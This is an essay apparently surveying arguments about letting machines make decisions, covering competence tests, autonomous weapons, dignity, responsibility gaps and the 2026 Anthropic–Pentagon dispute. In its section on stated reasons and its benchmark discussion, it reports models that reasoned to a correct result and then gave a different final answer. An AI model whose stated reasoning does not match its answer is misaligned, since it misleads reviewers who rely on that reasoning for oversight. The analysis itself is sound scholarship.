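To judge a machine's competence, Moor looked at two kinds of evidence: the record of its decisions and the reasons given for them. How much each counts depends on the standard for judging the decisions. Under what Moor called clear standards, every decision, or series of decisions, is plainly correct or incorrect, as with bets on a horse race. If a bettor keeps picking winners, it hardly matters whether she can explain how, and explanations do little to make up for repeated losses. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions are hard to classify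 either way. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor gives, for example, but a colleague can read the reasons for each one.

A single office may face both kinds of question. Calculating the cleaner's income only requires adding up four payslips, and the office could learn a lot about the software from a record of 10,000 such sums. Whether two adults at one address live as a couple is less clear-cut, and experienced officers might disagree about it, so the office would have to read the software's reasons.

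Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a champion, but Moor thought it would need a record of many games against varied opponents to establish its competence. His example of judging a program by its reasons instead of its record was MYCIN, an experimental program that used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections. MYCIN could show a doctor how it had reached a conclusion, so she could check that advice without knowing how often the program had been right. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, though they disagreed among themselves about some treatments.

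A language model's stated reasons are weaker evidence than MYCIN's, which came from the same rules that produced its advice. A language model writes out its reasoning as text, and its answer need not follow from that text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of simple tasks by researchers at Google, reports 132 cases in which a model made an error while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have approved all 42. Most of the 132 cases came from small, fast models.

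Moor thought that whenever a computer makes a decision, people should ask what it is supposed to be competent at and how anyone has demonstrated that competence. He imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when all it has done is find the 20% of employees with the least seniority. The computer can sort a staff list, but nobody has shown that it can judge whether the company should shrink, and it hasn't made that judgment. The benefits office should ask the same questions when a supplier says its software is "99% accurate", because the office doesn't yet know what task the software was accurate at or whose benefit claims it was tested on. Moor expected economic pressure to discourage people from asking, but he held them responsible for asking anyway.

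Moor rejected most permanent bans on computer decisions, including Joseph Weizenbaum's objection to computer judges, but he kept the ban on computers deciding our basic goals and values. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that anyone can keep to this, because values are intertwined with computer decision-making. The American payment error rate illustrates Johnson's point, because a dollar underpaid counts the same as a dollar overpaid. A developer who builds software to minimise that rate has already decided how much a family's missing food money matters compared with a loss to the state. The office can use Moor's approach to measure how well the software meets a standard, but someone still has to choose the standard.

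### Thompson: why the tests may not exist

Moor assumed that people could collect the evidence if they took the trouble, but Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argued that for many important decisions they could not. *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Thompson, 1985) starts from how societies authorise people. A recognised body trains and evaluates doctors and pilots before they work unsupervised. Thompson asked what could play that role for a machine built to do one job.

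The obvious way to find out whether a machine is competent is a field test, in which it does the job and someone counts its mistakes. But nobody can test a system for launching nuclear missiles this way, because a single failure would be intolerable and nobody can stage a realistic attack. Thompson thought the same problem affects any system that must respond quickly to rare events, and that it gets worse as the potential harm from a wrong decision increases.

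Designers can test the machine in a simulation instead. But they have to decide which features of the world matter, and they will tend to choose the same ones they chose when they specified the machine. Anything they forgot the first time will be missing from the simulation too, so the machine will pass. Even a mathematical proof that the machine meets its specification doesn't show that the specification covers the right things.

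Thompson's example of a machine that people can safely trust is the thermostat. The consequences of failure are minor, and anyone can see that temperature is almost always the only thing that determines whether the furnace should be on. His contrasting example is an American missile-warning radar that raised an alert in 1960 after picking up echoes from the rising moon. The radar met its specification, which did not account for the moon. Designers who hadn't thought of the moon would not have included it in a simulation either.

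People can sometimes make up for such an omission by considering something that normally has no bearing on the decision. An officer might recognise the address on the cleaner's lease as a building that burned down last week, although the form has nowhere to record a fire. Thompson called this ability general intelligence and concluded that any sufficiently complex task that appreciably affects people needs something close to it.

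That leads to what he called a paradox. Even if engineers built a machine with general intelligence, an examiner would still have to confirm that it could cope with the unexpected, and Thompson thought this ability "almost by definition not susceptible to reliable test". Any situation the examiner includes is one that somebody expected. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, might satisfy academics, but Thompson asked whether you would bet your life on it. He would trust only a test in which the machine had to pass as human in ordinary life. He also wanted a judge to have a sense of responsibility, which is as much a moral requirement as one of competence.

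Thompson's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. He wrote that no narrow decision-making system of the kind he was discussing should ever act autonomously, yet he accepted systems that designers can test exhaustively in simulation. In a footnote, he also judged the automated power grid probably worth its risks, even though a failure in 1965 had blacked out much of the American East Coast. The grid usually worked, and its failures were very inconvenient but unlikely to cost many lives. Benefits software could pass the same ordinary risk assessment. An office can run the software alongside its officers for a year, compare the results and repay anyone it has underpaid. Thompson's objection to field tests applies fully only where failures are both rare and catastrophic.

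Nobody gives language models a complete list of the features that matter, so a model might flag the burned building without being told to look for fires. This weakens Thompson's claim that a machine can't notice what its designers left out. But without such a list, the examiner has no specification to check for gaps.

Thompson did not think that putting a person in charge was an easy solution either. He wrote that someone who pushes a button when a light comes on provides no useful supervision. He took the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as evidence that engineers were a long way from combining people and machines effectively under pressure. He also doubted that it was rational to ask any person, machine or combination of the two to decide within eight minutes whether a missile attack was under way and to launch missiles in reply. If he was right, premises 1 to 3 can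 all be true and the conclusion still false, because no competent person is available to take over. It would then be better to stop asking anyone to make that decision.

### Why judges and doctors need no such test

If Thompson's standard rules out machines because their competence is untested, it may rule out people as well, as Thompson himself saw. The procedures that qualify doctors, judges, pilots and teachers largely take for granted that candidates have an ordinary human sensitivity to whatever matters in a situation. Nobody examines judges, for example, on their ability to notice the unexpected.

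We have a different kind of evidence about people than about machines. We have lived among people all our lives, and we know that human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can follow a contract dispute can almost certainly count the people in the courtroom, so a person's passing a law exam is evidence of many abilities the exam doesn't test. When an unfamiliar machine passes the same exam, we can't assume it has those other abilities.

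This justifies asking for more evidence about machines, but not for perfection. Suppose the benefits officers get eight claims in 100 wrong and the software gets two wrong. Unless the software's errors are much worse, claimants are better off with the software, even if nobody can certify that it would cope with fires and forged leases. The officers may not cope with those either. Moor compares the machine with the person who would otherwise decide, which seems fairer than Thompson's demand that the designers foresee everything that could conceivably be relevant.

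Professions judge people partly by how they perform, not only by assumptions about human nature. Junior doctors, for example, treat patients under supervision before they work alone, which tests their skills in practice and limits the harm from mistakes. An institution could extend a machine's authority in stages for the same reason.

There is still good reason to hold the software to a higher standard than a new officer. An officer who misreads payslips affects only the claims she handles, while faulty software can make the same mistake in all 10,000 claims.

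### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the argument from limited capability was central to a dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

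By mid-month the department was considering scaling back or ending the partnership, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). A senior official had complained that negotiating individual uses with the company wasn't practical, and said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had been more willing to work with the Pentagon.

On Thursday 26 February, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell gave Anthropic until 5:01 the next afternoon to allow the use of its AI for "all lawful purposes". ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that Parnell also denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If Anthropic refused, the department would end the partnership and label the company a supply chain risk. Military officials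 had also threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force the company to comply, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the same day. The part of the statement about weapons follows the numbered argument closely. Amodei argued that a failure would put soldiers and civilians at risk and that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough", so Anthropic would not supply them for this purpose. The company accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and it had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. The offer suggests that Anthropic did not think it wrong in principle for machines to kill.

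Anthropic objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, calling it a violation of fundamental rights. A more reliable model would not change that and, if anything, would make the surveillance more thorough.

On the Friday, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic repeated its reasons and said that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. It objected that the government had historically reserved this designation for US adversaries.

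Parnell posted his demand before Amodei's statement, so it did not answer the point about reliability. The demand raised a question of authority, namely whether a supplier may restrict what its military customer can lawfully do. The numbered argument doesn't help much with this question, because it requires someone to show that the machine is competent without specifying who has to be convinced. Anthropic probably knows more than the department about how its models fail, but nobody elected it to set military policy. The department has the legal authority, but it also has an interest in acquiring new weapons.

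Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection of Anthropic's terms as strong evidence that the department probably won't keep serious limits on the weapons it develops. The exchange doesn't prove that much, since the department denied wanting weapons without human involvement. But the denial offers less protection than it may seem to, because under Directive 3000.09 a weapon can be lawful even if nobody approves each target.

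Anthropic also did not specify in its statement how reliable a model would have to be before the company changed its position. Thompson would have doubted that anyone could devise a test of that reliability, since a firing range contains only the situations its designers thought of.

### What "limited" means at the end of 2026

AI systems are no longer limited in the way they were in Moor's day. Kelly and colleagues list recent results that include gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Their own test measures how consistently the same kinds of model complete tasks that most people find easy.

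It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel got it wrong, and kept a family only if at least three out of four people answered its original question correctly. Each of 18 models then answered every question six times, without tools such as web search.

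The researchers calculated how often a model answers a question correctly on one try. They also calculated the chance that it answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, a much stricter score that requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
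| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Small differences on one try become large ones over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points in the first column and 29.4 points in the second, although 4.4 of those points come from refusals to answer, which count as failures. None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary work, because the researchers chose questions that were hard for earlier models.

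On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The benefits office could find these errors by testing each case once. The other half came from questions that a model got right only some of the time. Software with this fault could process the cleaner's claim correctly in a trial and then get it wrong when her rent depended on it, even though neither the software nor the claim had changed.

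Success on one question did not guarantee success on a near-copy either. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. We trust a human professional, such as a judge, with situations that no exam covered because human abilities tend to occur together. That reasoning does not extend to a model, which can fail on a case that closely resembles one it has just handled correctly.

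About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects. Letting models reason for longer helped far more with symbols than with pictures. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort, its stricter score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. An office that works from photographs of payslips should give this weakness more weight than results on the Riemann hypothesis.

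In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question whose details the researchers had changed. For instance, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the key condition was different. This resembles Thompson's worry about unexpected circumstances, except that here the unusual detail was in the question and the model still missed it.

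Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final test correctly. The best models did better on one try, even though the selection favoured people. The researchers did not ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%. People and models also tended to fail on different tasks. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

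A human reviewer whose weaknesses differ from the machine's may catch its errors, which gives some support to human review. A second model may be a poorer check because it may share the first one's weaknesses. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of 18 models failed on the same version.

Evidence from longer tasks shows a similar unevenness. The coding company Cognition tests whether AI-written software changes meet maintainers' standards. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), it reports that models still struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in the October results, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in Anthropic's own comparison in November. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has little obvious reason to exaggerate these weaknesses. An unstated constraint is much like a consideration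 missing from the specification, which is where Thompson expected machines to go wrong.

AI companies also keep people involved in their own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures how often people took part, not how many of the changes would have failed without them.

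At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October finding, though a lab could gain a lot from AI while its staff still directed most of the work.

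OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a model. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) still described its coding agents' performance as uneven.

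To settle premise 3, the benefits office would therefore have to run its own software repeatedly on real payslips, including photographed ones, and on near-copies of the same claim, and compare the results with its officers' results. Buying the model with the highest score wouldn't be enough. The software might prove competent to add up typed figures long before it could be trusted to read a crumpled payslip.

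## Ethical objections to letting machines decide, however capable they are

Suppose the benefits office runs all those tests and finds that its software makes fewer mistakes than the officers do. That would answer the worry about competence, but some people would still object to letting the software turn down the cleaner's claim.

Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, divides the debate about autonomous weapons into two questions, "Can they do it?" and "Should they do it?" (Heyns, 2017). He complains that most discussions stop after the first. Someone who answers no to the second will still object even if the machines perform better in tests.

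Some people who object to letting machines decide want a person to make the decision. Others would settle for a person who can review the machine's decision, or for somebody who has to answer for the result, and either could cost the office much less.

### Weizenbaum: correct decisions on the wrong basis

In 1966, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, an early chatbot that relied on simple tricks. He was troubled that users believed the computer was intelligent. In his 1976 book, summarised in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, so it can in principle be programmed. Choosing takes judgment, which can draw on emotion and compare very different things without first turning them into numbers.

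Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might be "correct". He objected that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). If a program recommended that a court place a child with her father, and a wise judge would have chosen the same home, Weizenbaum's objection would still apply. He thought that whatever intelligence the program had would be alien to human concerns, including what it is like to lose a child.

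He compared computers to people from outside a culture, who therefore decide its affairs on inappropriate grounds. Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence, and that an informed outsider can decide competently. A visiting doctor may treat a remote community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be very good at choosing drugs for an infection even though it never catches one.

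Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If he meant the machine's internal operation, how closely it resembles a person's depends on how one describes it. Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead, as human players do, but scored each position with a polynomial. If Weizenbaum meant the reasons a machine could offer, Moor saw nothing that would make them necessarily bad. A computer might conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice.

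This is a good reply to the claim that outsiders must decide badly, but it doesn't quite answer Weizenbaum, who had already accepted that the decisions might be correct. A doctor's background makes no difference to whether a drug cures an infection. A prison sentence, however, is partly an act of condemnation, and it may matter whether the judge who imposes ten years has any idea what ten years in prison is like. Thompson had something similar in mind when he asked for judges with a sense of responsibility. But Moor was entitled to want an argument, and Weizenbaum mostly just asserted that it matters. He called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

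Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI system's prediction of how a good human judge would decide a case is not a valid judicial decision, even if the prediction is accurate. A valid decision has to rest on a legal rationale, but the prediction rests on correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

Moor considered the machine's workings and its stated reasons separately, but this argument is about the connection between them. A court that owes a tenant an explanation for her eviction must give her the reasons that decided the case, not a well-written text that played no part in the decision. The worry is realistic, since some models in the Google test worked out one answer and then gave another. It also applies to people, since a judge can make up her mind first and look for precedents later.

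Progress in AI makes part of this argument less convincing, because a system that can produce computer-checkable mathematical proofs is harder to dismiss as merely matching syntax. Still, a proof is valid regardless of how it was produced, whereas the validity of a verdict may depend on how it was reached.

Weizenbaum was inconsistent about whether better computers would change his objection. He wrote that computers decide "always and necessarily" on bases no human being should accept, which means no improvement would help. But he also wrote that people should not yet give computers "tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody knew how to make a computer wise, and that reason would not apply to a wise computer. On either reading, he wanted a person to make the decision. The basis of a machine's ruling stays the same if a judge signs it for the machine's reasons, but becomes hers if she works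 through the case and agrees for reasons of her own.

### Individual justice: whether the rule fits the case

Weizenbaum wrote about courts and psychiatry, but many automated decisions apply fixed rules to large numbers of people. A claimant may have a grievance about such a decision even though the software followed the rules exactly. Suppose a cleaner's employer underpays her for six months and then pays all the arrears in March. Under the rules, income counts in the month when it arrives, so the software reads her payslips correctly and cuts her next benefit payment to nothing. The rule makes sense for people whose income has gone up, but she has only received wages she was already owed.

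The computer scientist Reuben Binns has applied the idea of individual justice to automated decisions. Individual justice means treating a person as an individual, which takes judgment about whether a general rule fits the case. An office that handles claims could add a rule about arrears, for example, but that rule would have its own unforeseen exceptions, so at some point someone has to look at the particular claimant.

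Heyns makes the same point about killing by comparing autonomous weapons with a mandatory death penalty. A legislature that orders judges to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria has decided before anyone has considered the accused. Many people think this violates the right to life. Heyns thinks whoever programs an autonomous weapon is in the same position, because they settle hypothetical cases in advance.

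The comparison involves no machine. Legislators commit the wrong, and the remedy is to let a judge depart from the rule. By the same logic, a benefits officer who must apply the March rule to the letter treats the cleaner no more individually than the software does, so adding an officer helps only if she has some discretion.

*Proceduralizing control and discretion*, a study of human oversight in EU policy, argues that the law personalises decisions through discretion, which provides proportionality and common sense and prevents gross miscarriages of justice. British and Australian courts already protect discretion to some extent. A person may be able to challenge a decision if the official relied so heavily on software that she never exercised the discretion the law gave her. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, takes this point from a book by the legal scholar Yee-Fui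 Ng, who adds that American law has no such doctrine.

Software that predicts instead of following fixed rules raises a different problem. COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice, estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that such tools infringe the right to be treated as an individual, a deeper wrong that reforms to make them fairer and more accurate don't address. Sabera relies on negative retributivism, the view that courts must not punish people more than they deserve. If a man gets an extra year because people with similar records often reoffend, he has done nothing to deserve it, even if the forecast is excellent.

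One can reply that people generalise too. A judge who thinks a young man looks like trouble is also making a forecast, based on fewer cases than a machine would use, and perhaps on prejudice. Discretion can also be unfair. An officer may spread one claimant's arrears over six months and refuse to do it for the next, and neither will know she treated them differently.

Better machines weaken the objection to rule-following software. An older program might have a field for income but no way to record that the money was arrears. A language model can read the cleaner's covering letter, distinguish a lump sum from a pay rise, and refer her claim to an officer. The office would then need human review only for unusual cases.

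In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers weapons that would contact a human operator whenever they met an ethical question they couldn't resolve. He argues that recognising a hard question takes judgment of the same order as answering it, so if we can't trust a machine to decide, we also can't trust it to refer the right questions to a person. This is a serious problem once a weapon has fired, but a benefits office can reduce the damage by checking a sample of the claims its software didn't refer and by letting claimants ask for a review.

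Sabera's objection would hold however accurate the predictions became. But it applies to any punishment based on prediction, whether a machine or a person does the predicting, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's hunches wouldn't answer it.

### Judges who could themselves be judged

A defendant might accept that a machine would consider every detail of his case and still feel that it should not judge him. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a democratic reason for this feeling. They argue that those who judge should be liable to be judged in turn, so that they are vulnerable to the process and effects of decisions like their own. They call this role-reversibility. A juror can see that she could have been the defendant, and when she votes to convict, citizens are in a sense governing themselves. A machine that sends people to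 prison does not meet this condition because it cannot be imprisoned itself.

Their main example is the criminal jury. They think role-reversibility is one of the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't claim it was the main historical reason for having them. They also suggest, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that role-reversibility would justify keeping some judgments human even if machines became superior "in every utilitarian sense". It adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Suppose, for example, that a program takes two years off the sentence of every first offender who looks after a sick parent. A defendant who meets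 the conditions can then demand the reduction as a right, so it no longer looks much like mercy.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility matters when people do the judging, but describes it as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends and argues that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, a human judge may avoid favouring harsh rules because she could stand trial under them herself. A court with an AI judge might not need that check, as long as the voters and legislators who chose its rules also had to live under them.

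The ideal of role-reversibility also fits existing institutions rather loosely. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, and a salaried benefits officer may not expect to claim the payments she calculates. If the ideal requires only that she could conceivably lose her job and have to apply, it protects claimants very little. If it requires a real prospect of that happening, many human decisions already fall short of it.

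Technical progress probably affects this objection to machine judges less than any other, unless machines become able to stand trial themselves. The objection requires a human to make the decision, because a judge who only reviewed the machine's verdicts would be sharing the role with something that nobody can put on trial. Mercy may require less human involvement, since a governor can pardon someone or shorten a sentence after a court has imposed it, and could do the same after a machine's verdict.

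### Dignity and machines that choose whom to kill

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have often argued that these weapons can't tell civilians from fighters. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that this argument could make the weapons acceptable once they can make the distinction. Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to put human dignity first.

Heyns made the dignity argument in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, and held that, if it is, no level of technical competence can justify doing so. The argument applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. In Heyns's view, an army that may lawfully kill an enemy soldier in battle may not necessarily leave that decision to a machine.

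Heyns takes one of his reasons from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the laws of war implicitly require a human decision before anyone uses lethal force. People have no authority to kill without applying their minds to it, and they can't delegate a power they don't have. A death that no person has deliberated about would therefore be arbitrary, even if the weapon hit a lawful target.

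Heyns adds that killing in war currently has to be lawful, and a person then has to think it necessary in the particular case. A weapon built to use all the force the law allows would have shot down the damaged Allied bomber that the German pilot Franz Stigler came across in December 1943. Stigler escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross.

The target also loses any hope of appealing to the enemy's humanity, and becomes an object to be destroyed. Heyns admits that soldiers in modern war rarely get a real chance to do this, but thinks it matters that the chance has never disappeared completely. He is also concerned for the people on whose behalf the weapon kills, because they give up the chance to make a moral choice and take responsibility for it. Human Rights Watch objects that the machines are not alive and so cannot understand or respect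 the value of the lives they take.

In a survey of the debate, Sharkey (2018) cites a study for Germany's Böll Foundation that separates arguments about the duty of whoever kills to exercise judgment from arguments about the right of the person killed. Asaro's argument belongs to the first group, and the argument about losing the chance to plead for mercy belongs to the second.

Heyns requires someone to deliberate at some point in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot. If a commander sends a weapon into an area he knows has no civilians, Heyns counts this as human control from the "wider loop". His standard is fairly close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But Heyns also condemns decisions to kill that people make in advance and in the abstract, and it's unclear how large the area or how long the mission would have to be for the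 commander's choice to count as one.

Several critics think the objection lacks an explanation. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that opponents have struggled to say why it should matter morally whether a soldier dies by a machine's decision or a person's. Sparrow, who sympathizes with the opponents, tries to explain it using Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must relate to our enemies as persons. When a machine picks the target, there seems to be no person relating to the enemy in this way.

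Sparrow then raises a strong objection to his own explanation. The killer may be the officer who launched the machine, with the machine only a tool. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If respect for the enemy is possible with those weapons, it seems possible with autonomous ones too. The comparison may also lead people to think worse of landmines.

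Sparrow's fallback argument is that using such a weapon expresses contempt for the people it kills. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow takes public hostility to killer robots as a sign that, by present conventions, sending a machine to kill people treats them like vermin. This argument explains the intuition against such weapons better than the missing relationship does. It also makes the objection less permanent, because conventions change and people might get used to these weapons as they have to missiles.

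In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises a practical problem with the objection that autonomous weapons violate their victims' dignity. Armed forces will probably prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or by remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, only its operators will know whether it was set to autonomous, so no one else could tell whether the killing violated the victim's dignity. Baker accepts that a secret violation is still a violation, as with a peeping Tom whom nobody catches. But the laws of war are mostly meant to limit physical harm, and he thinks an invisible wrong is an awkward basis for regulating weapons.

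The meaning of "dignity" is also disputed. Sharkey quotes Steven Pinker, who called it "a squishy, subjective notion" in a dispute about bioethics. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher wants to limit it to basic individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. He agrees that living under autonomous weapons could cause civilians such dread that it violated their dignity, but Sharkey notes that remote-controlled drones could do the same. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Pop quotes Asaro and Heyns and finds that their side hasn't spelled out its reasons. In Sharkey's summary, Pop argues that any weapon that kills a person takes away their capacity to choose, so a Kantian idea of dignity based on that capacity doesn't single out autonomous weapons.

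Some defenders of autonomous weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, expect them to kill fewer civilians than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. If they are right, acting on the ethical objection would mean more civilian deaths. Heyns answers that the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere survival, but that would be hard to defend to a family that a more accurate weapon would have spared. Some writers therefore appeal to what the civilians would prefer. Sparrow calls this a red herring, because people who must choose between robots and badly trained soldiers with guns haven't freely consented to either. Sparrow seems right about consent, but the civilians' preference is still evidence of which they think would harm them less.

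The dignity objection therefore requires that a human make the decision, and better targeting doesn't weaken it. A machine that was itself a moral agent might weaken it, but Sharkey doubts that such a machine will ever exist.

### The responsibility gap

A court can try a soldier who commits a war crime, but if a machine causes the same harm, there may be nobody the court can fairly blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control, but machines that learn may behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users could have predicted.

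Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007 with the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could behave unexpectedly, the commander didn't order the attack on those soldiers, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

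Heyns's report to the UN Human Rights Council considers who else might be held responsible. Military law already holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates, but only if they knew or should have known what the subordinate was planning and failed to act. A commander may not understand an autonomous weapon's programming well enough to meet that condition. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but many people help build such a weapon, and perhaps none of them understands all of it. Victims would also have to bring the case in a foreign country, often without the money to do so.

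The report nevertheless lists ways to fill the gap. An army could assign responsibility to a named person before using the weapon. It could fit recording devices and review the footage after every death. States could divide responsibility among several people, change the rules on command responsibility, or accept more of it themselves. If none of this worked, Heyns thought the weapon should be unlawful.

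The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody chose to use the machine. A commander who launches an aircraft he knows to be unpredictable may not have chosen its target, but he took the risk, and we blame people for reckless risks even when they couldn't foresee exactly what would happen. Moor argued similarly in 1979 that a computer can cause harm but nobody can sue it, so the duty to question its use stays with people.

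Sparrow has since softened his position. In *Robots and respect* he grants that the argument is controversial and probably depends on a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one he uses there. Some planned weapons may have no agency, in which case they carry out the intentions of whoever commands their use.

Compensation and blame are separate questions for the benefits office. A law could make the office repay every claimant whom its software underpaid, whether or not anyone was at fault, and the cleaner would get her $110. Blame is harder to assign, and could become harder still as the software improves. If the software wrongly cuts one claim in ten, the manager who switched it on was reckless. But if it wrongly cuts one in a million after years of careful testing, a family may lose its rent money without anyone having done wrong. There would be fewer such families, and human institutions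 also cause harm through honest mistakes. An objection remains only if a victim is owed someone to blame, as well as someone who has to put things right.

The argument requires only that a person or body answer for the result. Nobody has to read each claim, as long as the people who chose the software, set its limits and decided to keep using it can't deny responsibility for what it does.

### The moral crumple zone

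Institutions can also fill a responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

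Elish's cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Thompson took as evidence of how badly people and machines work together. A valve had stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who did make mistakes, but they had been relying on a misleading light.

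*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) mentions two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max in which the pilots tried to override the software but couldn't save the aircraft. Someone who looked only at the chain of command would have concluded that the pilots were in control, because they were in the loop and seemed able to correct the machine.

The benefits officer who has to approve 40 claims a day could end up in the same position. If the cleaner complains about her $180, the office can produce a record with the officer's name on it, and the supplier can say that its software only made a recommendation. Neither has to explain why the officer had so little time or why her screen didn't list the payslips. The officer may deserve some blame if she had ten free minutes and didn't open the file, but how much depends on what she could have seen and changed.

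Heyns would apportion blame according to how much control each person had. He also warns that making everyone responsible in effect leaves no one responsible. An office that wants its reviewers to be accountable therefore has to give them the means to review decisions properly. If it can't, it would be more honest to remove the approval step and have the manager answer for the software. Better machines don't solve this problem, because an officer has less reason to suspect an error by software that almost never makes one, but can still take the blame if her name is on the letter.

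### Contesting a decision

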